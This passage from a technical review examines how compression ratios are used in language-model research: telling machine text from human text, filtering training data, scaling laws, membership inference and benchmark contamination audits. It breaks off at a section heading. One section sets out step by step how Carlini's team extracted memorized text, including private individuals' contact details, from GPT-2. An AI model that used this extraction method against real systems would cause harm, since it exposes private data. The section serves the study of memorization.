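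A classifier that combined compression measures with word statistics still distinguished Moltbook text from Reddit text with 88 percent accuracy. Two sources can therefore be easy to separate even when the compression ratio alone barely distinguishes them. The same method scored 93 percent on the continuations, but that corpus has six machine texts for every human one, so labeling every text "machine" would score about 86 percent if the test set had the same proportions.

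### The opposite result

Creanga and Dinu compressed 200 texts from M4, a dataset for testing detectors of machine text (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2023). Compressed size divided by original size was 0.541 for human text and 0.587 for machine text, so the human text compressed more. The equivalent compression ratios, original size divided by compressed size, are 1.85 and 1.70.

| | Hadad and colleagues, continuations | Creanga and Dinu |
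|---|---|---|
| Source of machine text | GPT-4o and Llama 3 models | Mostly BLOOMZ |
| Models' task | Continue a passage | Write from a title, question or similar prompt |
| Length | 466 to 489 words | No matching reported |
| Higher compression ratio | Machine | Human |

The second result is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference is 0.046, and its standard error would be about 0.005 if half of the 200 texts were human.

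GPT-2's perplexity on the same texts was 30.2 for machine text and 40.0 for human text, so the machine text was more predictable to GPT-2 even though gzip compressed it less. Both results can be true because a predictable text may contain few repeated strings.

Whether machine text has lower perplexity than human text depends on which model wrote it and which model scores it. In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured the perplexity of human text and the output of 11 models, using two scoring models. Text from Cohere's model had a lower average perplexity than human text under LLaMA 7B (5.7 against 9.1) but a higher one under GPT-2 XL (23.7 against 21.2). Text from MPT, another of the 11 models, had a higher perplexity than human text under both.

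### What could explain the disagreement

Differences in length could account for Creanga and Dinu's whole result. M4 requires English texts to have at least 1,000 characters but does not make them the same length. Its human texts contain 228 different words on average and its BLOOMZ texts 136, which suggests that the human texts are longer. Creanga and Dinu's verb counts also suggest this, with 61.6 verbs per human text and 50.2 per BLOOMZ text.

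If gzip used a fixed 150 bytes plus 0.44 bytes for each byte of text, a 1,500-byte text would have a compression ratio of 1.85 and a 1,000-byte text a ratio of 1.69. These ratios almost exactly match the reported figures, with no difference in style. But length can't explain the perplexity result, because shorter texts tend to have higher perplexity.

This objection applies much less to the continuations from Hadad and colleagues, who matched the number of words rather than bytes. A model that uses longer words would therefore gain a little, but probably not much.

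The choice of generator is another strong candidate, because the two studies have hardly any models in common. It mattered in Hadad and colleagues' data, where GPT-4o's text differed most from human writing, with Llama's in between. The settings matter too. Wang and colleagues used a repetition penalty for BLOOMZ's scientific abstracts, and Dugan and colleagues found that such a penalty greatly reduced repetitiveness in every model they tried it on. Because Creanga and Dinu's machine text comes mostly from BLOOMZ, their figures can't separate the effect of that model from the effect of machine writing in general.

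Those abstracts could help test whether length explains the lower compression. They contain more distinct words than the human abstracts (159 against 128), so they are probably not shorter. If they still compressed less, length would not be the reason, although the repetition penalty might be. Creanga and Dinu don't give separate ratios for each domain, so their published results don't show whether these abstracts compressed less.

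For the same reason, nobody can tell whether the 200 human and machine texts came from the same mix of domains. In Hadad and colleagues' corpus, every continuation has a human counterpart, so a difference in genre can't have produced the gap. But the gap is an average over six genres, and it may be reversed in some of them, as it was on Moltbook.

Creanga and Dinu suggest that the explanation is vocabulary, because models choose safe continuations but use a wider range of words than people do. As evidence, they report that 76 percent of the verbs in a BLOOMZ text were distinct, compared with 57 percent in a human text. Such percentages fall as texts get longer, but the difference in length between the two texts looks too small to explain all of this gap.

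In counts over whole collections, human text had a wider vocabulary than machine text. Wang and colleagues found that people used more different words than any of the six generators in M4. Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, compared two collections of 8 million tokens each. The human texts contained 122,758 different words and the machine texts 46,260. The machine texts also repeated four-word sequences more often. For example, "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the machine texts and 870 times in the human texts.

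Both findings can be true, because a model may avoid repeating a word within one answer and then use the same words in the next. Gzip can't detect that repetition when it compresses each answer separately. But varied wording within a text doesn't guarantee that it will compress poorly. GPT-4o's continuations had a fairly high share of different words and still compressed further than human ones. Grokipedia's articles also compressed further than Wikipedia's, although they spread their word use more evenly.

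Instruction tuning is the only factor we can test fairly directly with Hadad and colleagues' data, which include text from tuned and untuned versions of the same Llama models. Tuning made the text more like human writing, but a difference remained. GPT-4o is also tuned, yet its text was furthest from human writing, and text from BLOOMZ, another tuned model, differed in the opposite direction, so tuning alone doesn't determine the direction of the difference.

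### A comparison that would decide

A cheap first step needs no new text. Someone could cut every English text in M4 to its first 1,000 characters and compress them again. M4 also contains texts on the same subjects from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and three other models, so the same test would show whether BLOOMZ is unusual. A full comparison would go further:

1. Collect human texts from before 2020 in several genres and have each model continue the same openings.
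2. Include BLOOMZ and GPT-4o to connect with the existing results, add current models, and use tuned and untuned versions where both exist. Run each with and without a repetition penalty.
3. Remove markup and use one style of dash and quotation mark, since a curly quotation mark takes three bytes and a straight one takes one.
4. Cut each machine text and its human counterpart to the same number of bytes, and repeat the test at 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 bytes.
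5. Measure gzip size, and perplexity under a model that wrote none of the texts.
6. Shuffle the words in every text and compress it again, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys the phrases.

If the BLOOMZ difference disappeared when the texts were the same size, length would explain it. If it remained and GPT-4o's text still compressed more than human text, the cause would be the model that generated the text. Shuffling the words would help show whether a gap comes from vocabulary, in which case it would remain, or from phrasing, in which case it would disappear. Results for each genre and model would be more useful than an overall average, because the existing data suggest that machine text does not consistently compress more or less than human text. BLOOMZ dates from 2022 and GPT-4o from 2024, so neither can represent the models that people use now.

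### Turning compression into a detector

A detector can use compression to measure whether a sample resembles known machine text, whether or not machine text compresses more in general. ZipPy, a free program from the security company Thinkst, uses LZMA to compress a body of text from ChatGPT and similar systems, then adds the sample to the end and compresses everything again. It labels the sample as machine text if the compression ratio rises and as human text if the ratio falls.

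Suppose the reference text has 100,000 bytes and compresses to 35,000, a ratio of 2.857. A 2,000-byte sample that shares many phrases with it might add 600 bytes to the compressed file, which raises the ratio to 2.865. A sample with less familiar wording might add 900 bytes and lower the ratio to 2.841. The ratio would stay the same if the sample added 700 bytes, the average compressed size of 2,000 bytes of the reference. The score is only the difference between the ratios before and after the sample is added, and Thinkst warns that it isn't a probability.

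A repetitive sample can also stay below 700 bytes, whoever wrote it. Thinkst found that ZipPy misjudged one human text because every line began with eight spaces, which compress well. The opposite error occurs when a text differs from the reference for reasons unrelated to its author, such as being in another language or full of invented names.

In Thinkst's own test, ZipPy scored 82 percent, apparently an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 80 percent for a detector based on the neural network RoBERTa. ZipPy processed nearly 5,000 documents in about two minutes, while the RoBERTa detector took over an hour and a half. But the test excluded text that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had produced without a prompt. ZipPy's performance dropped when Thinkst put back the GPT-3 samples, which included Czech prose and a list of numbers counting up to 1,280. To address this, Thinkst suggests replacing ZipPy's reference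 text with machine text closer to what the user wants to detect.

*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested ZipPy with its default settings on newer models and a wider range of writing. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 rewrote human texts, with instructions to avoid typical machine phrases. ZipPy was the weakest of four detectors, and its results depended heavily on the type of text. If the reported scores measure how well it recognized human writing, as they appear to, then it labelled nearly all blog posts as human, including almost all the machine versions. On the same reading, it labelled only 15 percent of the human-written essays by female students as human, but nearly half of the machine versions, so reversing its labels would have made them more accurate. The test changed the models and the subjects together, so it can't show which change reduced accuracy more.

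A detector can avoid part of the problem by comparing a sample with both human and machine text. *AIDetx* (Almeida, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) built one compression model from human text and another from machine text. Each model predicts the next character from the previous eight, and the detector chooses the class whose model needs fewer bits to encode the sample. Repeated spaces should matter less here, since both models can encode them in few bits. Accuracy was 97.6 percent on one dataset and 99.6 percent on another.

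However, the test texts came from the same datasets as the references, and Almeida and colleagues didn't test generators missing from the references. Results for other detectors suggest that accuracy would fall on such generators. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize BLOOMZ's Wikipedia articles from stylistic features such as punctuation and sentence length. It was 95 percent accurate on BLOOMZ but only about 54 percent accurate on articles from ChatGPT, where guessing would score 50 percent.

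### Keeping machine text out of a collection

Developers can't use a compression threshold to keep machine text out of a training corpus. A rule that removes highly compressible documents would work on text like GPT-4o's continuations, but in Creanga and Dinu's sample it would remove more human text than machine text. A rule that removes documents that compress poorly would fail on the continuations and would also discard short human documents.

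Even someone who knew which kind of text compresses more would misclassify many documents. If the ratios in Creanga and Dinu's sample follow a bell curve, a threshold halfway between the two groups' averages misclassifies about a quarter of each group. Using that threshold to filter a million documents, 10 percent of them machine-written, would remove about 75,000 machine texts and 225,000 human ones.

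A detector like ZipPy or AIDetx can do better if the developer knows which models wrote the unwanted text and on what subjects, and can supply matching references. Nobody has that information for an ordinary web crawl, and a document's date is better evidence. When Hadad and colleagues needed Reddit posts with as little machine text as possible, they used posts from before 2018 instead of selecting by compression ratio.

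## Filtering training data by compressibility

Developers usually discard part of the web text they collect before they train a language model on it. A compression ratio is quick to compute and can help find damaged documents, though it is a poor way to find machine-written ones. Pandey (2024), in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, reports hearing from researchers at leading AI companies that they already filter training data with compression algorithms. Olmo 3's developers have publicly described such a filter, which removes documents with very high or very low compression ratios.

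### Why remove both ends

A document may compress unusually well because it is mostly boilerplate, such as a catalogue with the same delivery notice under every item. One that hardly compresses may come from a failed extraction, such as when a PDF's damaged fonts turn the text into a jumble of symbols. It may also contain encoded data, such as the pictures some web pages store in Base64, a format that writes binary data with 64 characters. Each character takes up 8 bits but carries at most 6, so if the picture data is already compressed, its Base64 version can't average a compression ratio above about 1.33.

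Removing a fixed percentage of documents from each end of the range of compression ratios is simple because it doesn't require knowing the normal ratio for that kind of text. But it removes the same share however clean the collection is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents are damaged and all 50 lie at the extremes. Removing 20 percent at each end discards those 50 and 350 sound documents.

Compressing documents one at a time also misses text that recurs in other documents. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) describes a collection that compressed 2.7 to 4.7 times better as a whole than it did with exact duplicates and copied context removed.

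### Olmo 3's long documents

The last stage of Olmo 3's base training prepared the model for texts of up to about 65,000 tokens. For this stage, the Allen Institute for AI collected scientific PDFs from the web and converted them to text with a program called olmOCR. It then compressed the documents with gzip and removed the 20 percent that compressed most and the 20 percent that compressed least.

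The developers also tried filters based on LongPpl, a method for finding tokens that depend on distant text. For example, a symbol defined on page 2 of a paper may be hard to predict on page 60 unless the model can still read page 2. To find such tokens, they had Gemma 3 4B predict text with 4,000 tokens of context and again with 128,000. They counted how many tokens in each document depended on the longer context and measured how widely these were spread. Some filters removed the 20 percent of documents with the fewest such tokens or the narrowest spread, and others removed both extremes. None did better than filtering with gzip.

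gzip therefore did at least as well as a method that is much more expensive and directly targets long-range dependence. This doesn't show that the gzip filter improved the model, because *Olmo 3* gives no score for unfiltered documents. The LongPpl filters may have been no better than using no filter. The developers also relied mainly on RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding a fact hidden in a long text, so the comparison says little about other uses of long documents.

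Gzip can also miss repetition in such long texts, because it only looks for matches within the previous 32 KB. The shortest documents in the pool, at about 8,000 tokens, are already roughly that size. A 200-page file that contains the same 100-page report twice would therefore have an almost normal compression ratio. The filter is better suited to finding garbled pages and boilerplate that recurs at short intervals.

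The developers could lose good documents and still have enough data. Long documents made up 34 percent of the final stage, or 34 billion tokens for the larger model, and about 640 billion tokens were available.

### Selecting text that resembles a task

Compression can also help to choose training text for a particular purpose. Obbad, Mlauzi and colleagues (2024), in *ZIP-FIT*, start with examples of the target task, such as programming problems. Their program does the following:

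1. It computes the normalized compression distance (NCD) between a candidate text and each target example, using gzip.
2. It averages these distances and subtracts the average from 1 to get an alignment score.
3. It repeats this for every candidate and keeps those with the highest scores.

The 2-billion-parameter model Gemma2-2B was trained on about a million tokens chosen with ZIP-FIT and tested on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. ZIP-FIT was compared with DSIR, which matches the frequencies of words and word pairs, and with LESS, which is much slower.

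| Selection method | Solved in one attempt | Solved within ten attempts | Selection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 15.2% | 38.8% | None |
| ZIP-FIT | 18.9% | 41.8% | 32 seconds |
| DSIR | 18.0% | 44.3% | 97 seconds |
| LESS | 18.1% | 40.2% | 19 hours |

ZIP-FIT's lead over DSIR on single attempts amounts to about one and a half problems, and DSIR did better with ten attempts. The evidence for ZIP-FIT is stronger on speed and loss: models trained on the data it selected reached their lowest loss up to 85 percent faster than models trained on data selected by other methods.

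Some of its highest-scoring texts for the programming task were odd choices, including a sentence about a musician's albums, an advertisement for a picture of the night sky and a paragraph about a theatre. The sentence about albums scored 0.50, while the texts DSIR chose, mostly code, scored between 0.12 and 0.24. The fixed bytes in every gzip file may be partly responsible, since even the earlier sentences about the dog and the hound would score 0.44.

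Obbad and colleagues also found that selection got worse as they raised the compression level. They suggest that heavy compression removes subtle patterns, but the compressors they tested are lossless, so they remove nothing. But in classification, Hurwitz and colleagues found that a higher zstandard level usually helped, so the best setting probably depends on the task.

### Selecting text that ranks models correctly

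*Predictive Data Selection* (Shum, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models as compressors and looks for documents that better models compress more than worse models do. Its method, PreSelect, starts with 900,000 web documents and six Llama models with known average benchmark scores.

For each document, the method ranks the six models by their loss per character. The document's score is the share of the 15 pairs of models in which the model with the higher benchmark score also has the lower loss. If this holds for 12 pairs, the score is 0.8. Random characters should score about 0.5 on average, because no model can predict them and the ranking is due to chance. A document that every model compresses well can also have a low score, so the method doesn't simply favour predictable text.

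Running six models on a whole web crawl would take too much compute. Shum and colleagues instead trained fastText, a small and fast text classifier, on the 200,000 highest-scoring and 200,000 lowest-scoring documents, then used it to select the best 10 percent of a much larger collection. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks for models with 1 billion parameters.

| Training text | Tokens | Average score |
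|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 30 billion | 28.1 |
| Random documents | 300 billion | 31.3 |
| Documents with low perplexity | 30 billion | 29.1 |
| DCLM, a classifier that favours text like chatbot training data | 30 billion | 31.2 |
| PreSelect | 30 billion | 33.4 |

The model trained on text selected by PreSelect did better than one trained on ten times as much random text. The advantage remained at 3 billion parameters, where the model scored 39.5 with PreSelect and 34.7 with random text. The low-perplexity filter is the closest of these to an ordinary compression filter, since it keeps whatever one language model compresses well. It improved on random selection by only one point.

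PreSelect depends heavily on its reference models. In early trials with models from several families, the text it selected was no better than text chosen at random. The classifier also learned to score documents on features that have little to do with quality. Words such as "COVID-19", "coronavirus" and "2020" lower a document's score, perhaps because of what the Llama models' training data did or didn't include.

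### Whether gzip predicts how to train

Pandey makes a broader claim, that gzip can help to decide how large a model should be for a given collection of text. With a fixed computing budget, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. The usual formula for the resulting loss is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The other constants come from fitting the formula to training runs.

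Pandey generated six datasets from random grammars of increasing complexity, with compression ratios falling from 9.1 to 1.6. After training models on each, Pandey found that the less compressible the text, the more computation should go to additional data rather than additional parameters. Code compresses further than prose, so Pandey expected it to favour larger models, and estimated that using them could save 24 percent of the computation needed to match StarCoder, a programming model.

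Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in *Scaling Laws for Code*. They trained three models on code with the same amount of computation. The loss was 0.2568 with 20 tokens per parameter (a standard choice for prose), 0.2538 with 150 and 0.2585 with 424. Code therefore favoured a smaller model and more data than is standard for prose. They attribute this to repetition, since a model has to train on a lot of code before it encounters something new.

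Luo's result deserves more weight because it comes from real code and from runs with more than a thousand times as much text. Pandey's fitted formulas are also flawed because a loss can't be below zero, yet the value of E was negative for four of the five datasets listed, including −1,693 for one.

Researchers also disagree on whether repetitive training text is worse. Yin and colleagues argue that it is, if average quality stays the same. In *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data*, Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024) trained over 200 small models and fitted a formula that treats more compressible text as if there were more of it. Under their fitted constants, raising the compression ratio from 2.5 to 2.6 is equivalent to adding about 22 percent more tokens.

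Chang and colleagues used random web text, text selected to resemble the test tasks, and paraphrases by a language model, which were the least varied of the three. The compression ratio may only have reflected which kind of text a model was trained on, so repetition itself probably didn't cause the result. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the true scores, but they measured this on the same runs they had used to fit the formula.

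### What filters discard

A filter that applies the same upper and lower compressibility limits to every kind of document can change the mix of a collection. Suppose 150 of 1,000 documents are code, and all of them compress further than the prose. Removing the most compressible 20 percent would discard all the code but only 50 of the 850 prose documents. Statutes, songs with refrains, and text in scripts that use several bytes per character are also at risk of being removed for compressing too much. Tables of precise measurements and very short documents are more likely to be removed for compressing too little.

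*Olmo 3* doesn't break down what its gzip filter removed, but Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, tested other simple rules on 39.1 billion web documents. With the usual thresholds, the rules kept 32.6 percent of the documents. One rule, meant to catch garbled text, removed pages with too few letters, but it also discarded mathematics and LaTeX, the markup that scientists use for formulas. Li and colleagues lowered the required share of letters from 80 to 26 percent, loosened or dropped seven other rules, and exempted documents on mathematics, science and code. The new rules kept 87.3 percent.

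Some of the extra documents in the higher figure may have been poor, since a model that scored writing quality, coherence, completeness and safety then removed about a third of what the rules had kept. Still, the exemptions suggest that gzip filters would work better with separate limits for each format and language.

### Training on everything

A more radical response is to stop filtering. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it.

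| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| English | Documents that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Documents with few repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Documents with at least two common words such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass these and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | The best of the RefinedWeb documents, without duplicates | 2.1% |

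The repetition filter from the language model Gopher is the closest of the five filters to one that removes highly compressible documents. Mohri and colleagues didn't test a gzip filter.

They trained models of several sizes on each version, often passing through the text many times, and measured their loss on three collections of cleaner text. With little computation, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. With enough training, models of 330 million parameters or more did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. A model with 15 million parameters trained on the unfiltered text showed no sign of catching up with models of the same size trained on text from the first four filters. At every level of computation, at least two of the other datasets gave better results than the one produced by the repetition filter.

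Larger collections required much more training. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through 670 million unfiltered tokens to overtake the RefinedWeb version, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the full collection of 240 trillion tokens would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. They extrapolated a long way to reach this estimate, from samples that were less than a ten-thousandth the size of the full collection and probably contained a much smaller share of duplicates.

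They also added two kinds of useless text: invented words made of random letters, and real documents with their words shuffled. Both would tend to compress badly, so a gzip filter might well remove them. The random words did little harm to large models. The shuffled documents even helped, probably because words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together. After about 11 billion training tokens, a model with 330 million parameters did better with shuffled documents than without them, except when they outnumbered the normal text eight to one.

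These results are compatible with the gains from PreSelect, because the two studies were limited by different things. Shum and colleagues had more text than they could train on, so each poor document they rejected made room for a better one. Mohri and colleagues had plenty of computation but a fixed amount of text, so rejecting a document only meant repeating the others more often. Olmo 3's developers were in the same position as Shum and colleagues, with nearly twenty times as many tokens of long documents as they needed, so the case against filtering gives them little reason to keep their least and most compressible documents.

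Li and colleagues report that models trained on CuraWeb gained an average of 1.8 percent over models trained on other filtered datasets. This favours careful filtering over crude filtering, but doesn't show whether filtering is better than none. They also changed the filtering rules, deduplication and sampling together, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of them.

Mohri and colleagues expect some text, such as many copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen", to harm models of any size. In their mathematical account, a filter reduces this harm only if it keeps a smaller share of the wrong statements than of the right ones. A gzip filter cannot do this, because replacing "Paris" with "Copenhagen" barely changes a document's compressed size.

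## Finding training text and contaminated benchmarks with the zlib ratio

Developers rarely publish all the text they use to train a model, so people usually have to infer from the model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular novel, medical record or exam question. Researchers call this membership inference. A low loss on a text isn't enough evidence, because a model also tends to have a low loss on repetitive or commonplace text, even if it didn't train on it. The zlib ratio is meant to correct for this.

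### The formula and an example

The ratio compares the bits a model needs for a text with the bits zlib needs:

zlib ratio = −Σ log₂ p(token | earlier tokens) / (8 × zlib-compressed size in bytes)

A low ratio counts as evidence of memorization. The table shows the ratio for a repeated phrase, an ordinary paragraph and a serial number of random letters and digits. The model's code lengths are invented, and the zlib sizes are estimates.

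| Text | Characters | Model's code length | Average per token | zlib size | zlib ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love you." twenty times | 240 | 40 bits | 0.5 bits | 22 bytes | 0.23 |
| Ordinary paragraph | 240 | 240 bits | 4.8 bits | 170 bytes | 0.18 |
| Serial number, memorized | 40 | 15 bits | 0.6 bits | 48 bytes | 0.04 |
| Serial number, never seen | 40 | 207 bits | 8.3 bits | 48 bytes | 0.54 |

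The repeated phrase has the lowest average loss, so a test that uses only loss would rank it as the most likely to come from the training data. The zlib ratio ranks the memorized serial number first by a wide margin, because zlib also compresses the repeated phrase well.

Some versions of the score divide the average loss per token, rather than the total loss, by the compressed size of the whole text. This doesn't change the ranking if all the texts have the same number of tokens. Otherwise, a text twice as long as another in the same style gets about half the score, so it looks more like training data.

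### The extraction study of GPT-2

The ratio comes from *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, a study led by Nicholas Carlini that targeted the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. Carlini's team suspected that GPT-2 had unusually low losses on a few of its training texts, even though its average loss on training text was only about 10 percent lower than on other text. Many people took such a small gap to mean that a model had memorized almost nothing.

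They first generated 200,000 samples from GPT-2 and looked at those with the lowest perplexity. Some contained training text, but only text that occurs very often on the web, such as the MIT software licence. Most of the false alarms were repeated phrases. The team then ran a larger search:

1. They generated three sets of 200,000 samples, each 256 tokens long. One set started from an empty prompt. Another also started from an empty prompt but used a high temperature for the first 20 tokens, to vary the openings. The last continued the first 5 to 10 tokens of web pages.
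2. They ranked each set in six ways, which gave 18 lists.
3. They removed near-duplicates and took 100 samples from the top 1,000 of each list.
4. They searched the web for exact matches and confirmed them with GPT-2's developers, who had the training data.

The table shows how many of each 100 samples contained memorized text.

| Ranking | Empty prompt | High temperature at the start | Web page openings |
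|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Lowest perplexity in any 50 tokens | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Compared with the same text in lower case | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| Compared with medium-sized GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Compared with small GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| zlib ratio | 59 | 46 | 67 |

The zlib ratio found more memorized text than any other measure in all three sets. The 18 lists together contained 604 different memorized samples, including news stories, error logs, and the names and contact details of private individuals.

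The earlier serial number example overstates how well the ratio found rare strings. The zlib lists contained only one memorized string of random-looking characters, while the comparisons with small and medium GPT-2 found 13 and 10. This is probably because zlib also compresses ordinary English poorly. In the example, it uses 5.7 bits per character for the paragraph and 9.6 for the serial number, less than twice as many. A small language model that has memorized neither might use 1 bit per character for the paragraph and 5 for the serial number, so a memorized serial number would stand out much more in that comparison.

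A small model is a useful comparison because it memorizes less. One page in GPT-2's training data contained many Reddit links, some of them dozens of times. When prompted with the beginning that the links shared, the largest GPT-2 reproduced every tested link that occurred at least 33 times. The medium model reproduced about half as many, and the small model reproduced none.

The score of 67 out of 100 comes from samples at the top of a list of 200,000, where the team expected the most extreme cases, so it doesn't mean that the ratio can classify any text with 67 percent accuracy. Because the team checked only 1,800 of the 600,000 samples, the study doesn't show how much memorized text was further down the lists.

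### zlib as a stand-in for a second model

Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, give a theoretical reason for comparing a model with something else. They prove that, under idealized conditions, the best possible score for a text x is the same whether the question is if the model wrote x or if it trained on x:

Λ(x) = P_M(x) / P_Q(x)

Here P_M(x) is the probability the model gives the text, and P_Q(x) is the text's probability in human writing as a whole. For detecting machine text, this follows from a standard theorem in statistics that the best test between two known sources compares the probabilities they give to the evidence.

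For membership, the proof assumes a model that has learned its training set of N texts perfectly, so its probability for x is k/N, where k is the number of copies of x in the set. The proof compares how likely k copies would be if someone had deliberately included x with how likely they would be if all N texts were random samples of human writing. The result, k/(N × P_Q(x)), is the number of copies divided by the number expected by chance, and it equals Λ(x).

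Suppose the training set has a million pages and a software licence appears on one web page in a thousand. We would expect about 1,000 copies by chance, so finding 1,001 gives a score of 1.001 and is almost no evidence that anyone included a particular copy. A private letter might have an expected count of 0.0001, so a single copy would give a score of 10,000.

Real models don't learn their training sets perfectly, and most are now trained on each text only about once. So the theorem explains why a comparison helps, but doesn't guarantee that any particular test works.

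P_Q is unknown, so every test needs a substitute, such as another language model, a table of word frequencies or zlib. Since a compressed size can be read as a probability, zlib can serve as a crude model of human writing, even though it was not trained on any.

Zlib is a poor substitute for a good language model that has not seen the text, as the serial number example shows. On a logarithmic scale, Λ is the difference between two code lengths. With zlib, this difference is 1,120 bits for the ordinary paragraph and only 369 for the memorized serial number, so the paragraph would look far more suspicious. A good language model that had seen neither text might need 240 bits for the paragraph and 207 for the serial number. The differences would then be 0 and 192 bits, and the serial number would correctly rank higher. Dividing by the zlib size instead of subtracting keeps long English paragraphs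 from dominating the ranking, but the theorem no longer directly supports the score.

### Text that only looks memorized

A text can be predictable in ways that zlib can't detect. Carlini's team gave the numbers from 1 to 100 as an example of uninteresting text that GPT-2 produces with high probability. They hoped that comparisons such as the zlib ratio would filter out such text. But the list contains hardly any repeated three-character sequences, so zlib only compresses it to roughly 140 bytes, or 1,120 bits. A model that can count might need 20 bits. The zlib ratio would then be about 0.02, half that of the memorized serial number, even though the model could produce the list without having memorized any particular copy.

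The same applies to an alphabetical list of countries, a plain summary of a famous story or a polite business letter. Comparing against a second language model would correct for this, because that model would also predict these texts well.

Machine-written text causes a related problem. If the same score is best at detecting both training data and machine authorship, a text the model has never seen may look like training data because a similar model wrote it. Koike and colleagues cite earlier work in which membership tests often made this mistake. In their own experiments with 15 methods, those that were better at detecting training data also tended to be better at detecting machine-written text, with a rank correlation of 0.66.

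The zlib ratio was an exception, ranking 10th of the 15 at detecting membership and 14th at detecting machine text. On scientific abstracts written by a chat version of MPT, the loss alone had an AUROC of 0.986 and the zlib ratio had 0.470. The machine text in the sample was easier than the human text both for the model to predict and for zlib to compress, so the two effects cancelled out in the ratio. For example, if a human text takes 1,000 bits under the model and 5,000 under zlib, and a machine text takes 700 and 3,500, both have a ratio of 0.2.

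This cancellation could make the zlib ratio less likely than the loss to misclassify unseen machine text as training data. But it requires machine text to compress better than human text, and in Creanga and Dinu's sample machine text compressed worse.

### Near-chance results on ordinary text

Koike and colleagues tested the membership methods on Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public collection called the Pile. They compared training documents from the Pile with test documents, after a filter had removed overlapping text. The table gives the AUROC of the loss and the zlib ratio for the smallest and largest models tested.

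| Text | Loss, 160 million parameters | zlib ratio, 160 million | Loss, 12 billion | zlib ratio, 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.512 | 0.504 | 0.565 | 0.567 |
| Web pages | 0.501 | 0.511 | 0.527 | 0.536 |
| Medical papers | 0.509 | 0.515 | 0.540 | 0.542 |
| Scientific preprints | 0.546 | 0.542 | 0.581 | 0.572 |
| Hacker News discussions | 0.505 | 0.512 | 0.542 | 0.534 |
| GitHub code | 0.763 | 0.797 | 0.836 | 0.857 |
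| Mathematics exercises | 0.678 | 0.646 | 0.673 | 0.646 |

On the five kinds of prose, the zlib ratio was only slightly better than guessing and no better overall than the loss alone. For the largest model, the average AUROC was 0.550 with the zlib ratio and 0.551 with the loss. The best methods in the comparison scored a few points higher but still averaged below 0.60.

Memorization probably explains little of the much stronger results for code. The smallest model scored 0.797, although small models memorize far less than large ones. A method that compares each model with an even smaller Pythia model scored 0.373 to 0.436 on the same code, which is worse than guessing. So the training files were probably easier to predict in general than the test files. The overlap filter may have contributed, because programmers reuse a lot of code, and removing test files that share long sequences with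 the training data leaves the more unusual ones. The mathematics exercises show the same pattern, with a zlib ratio AUROC of 0.646 for both models.

These near-chance results are consistent with the 67 percent success rate with GPT-2, because the two experiments measured different things. Carlini's team looked for extreme cases among texts generated by GPT-2, which had gone through its training data about 12 times. AUROC measures whether a typical training document looks different from a typical unseen one. A model can memorize a few documents almost perfectly even if most of its training data looks like unseen text on this measure. The zlib ratio can therefore be useful for choosing which outputs to check, but a low ratio on its own is weak evidence that a particular document was in the training data.

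### From single texts to whole benchmarks

A signal too weak to show whether a model has seen a particular text may still reveal a difference between large groups of seen and unseen texts. If scores follow bell curves with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.55 means that the two groups' averages differ by about 0.18 standard deviations. With 1,000 texts in each group, this difference is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

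LLM Dataset Inference (2024) uses this principle to detect contamination. The auditor needs the suspect benchmark questions and a set of similar questions that were certainly not in the model's training data. The method computes several membership scores for each question and uses half of each set to learn how to combine the scores. It then tests on the other half whether the suspect questions look more like training data. The result depends on the two sets being alike in every other respect. If one set has slightly easier or longer questions, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations can arise without any contamination, and the result will look just as significant.

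Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, compared this method with two others on models for which they knew whether each dataset had been used in training. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference trains a language model to write imitation questions, so it doesn't need real unseen ones. It then tests whether a classifier can tell real text from imitations better when it has membership scores as well as the wording. CoDeC puts another example from the same dataset before each question. If the example usually makes the model less confident, that counts as a sign that the model was trained on the dataset.

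The zlib ratio is one of four membership scores in the two dataset inference methods, alongside perplexity and averages over the most and least probable tokens. CoDeC, the third method, doesn't use it. Across the paper's tables, the three methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases, or 60 percent.

| Method | Uses the zlib ratio | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | Yes | 105 of 144 (73%) |
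| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Yes | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| CoDeC | No | 71 of 144 (49%) |

These totals can't show how well the zlib ratio works by itself, since Zarzecki and colleagues didn't run the dataset inference methods without it. The methods were also tested on partly different cases, and an inconclusive result from CoDeC counted as an error.

### Why the audits failed

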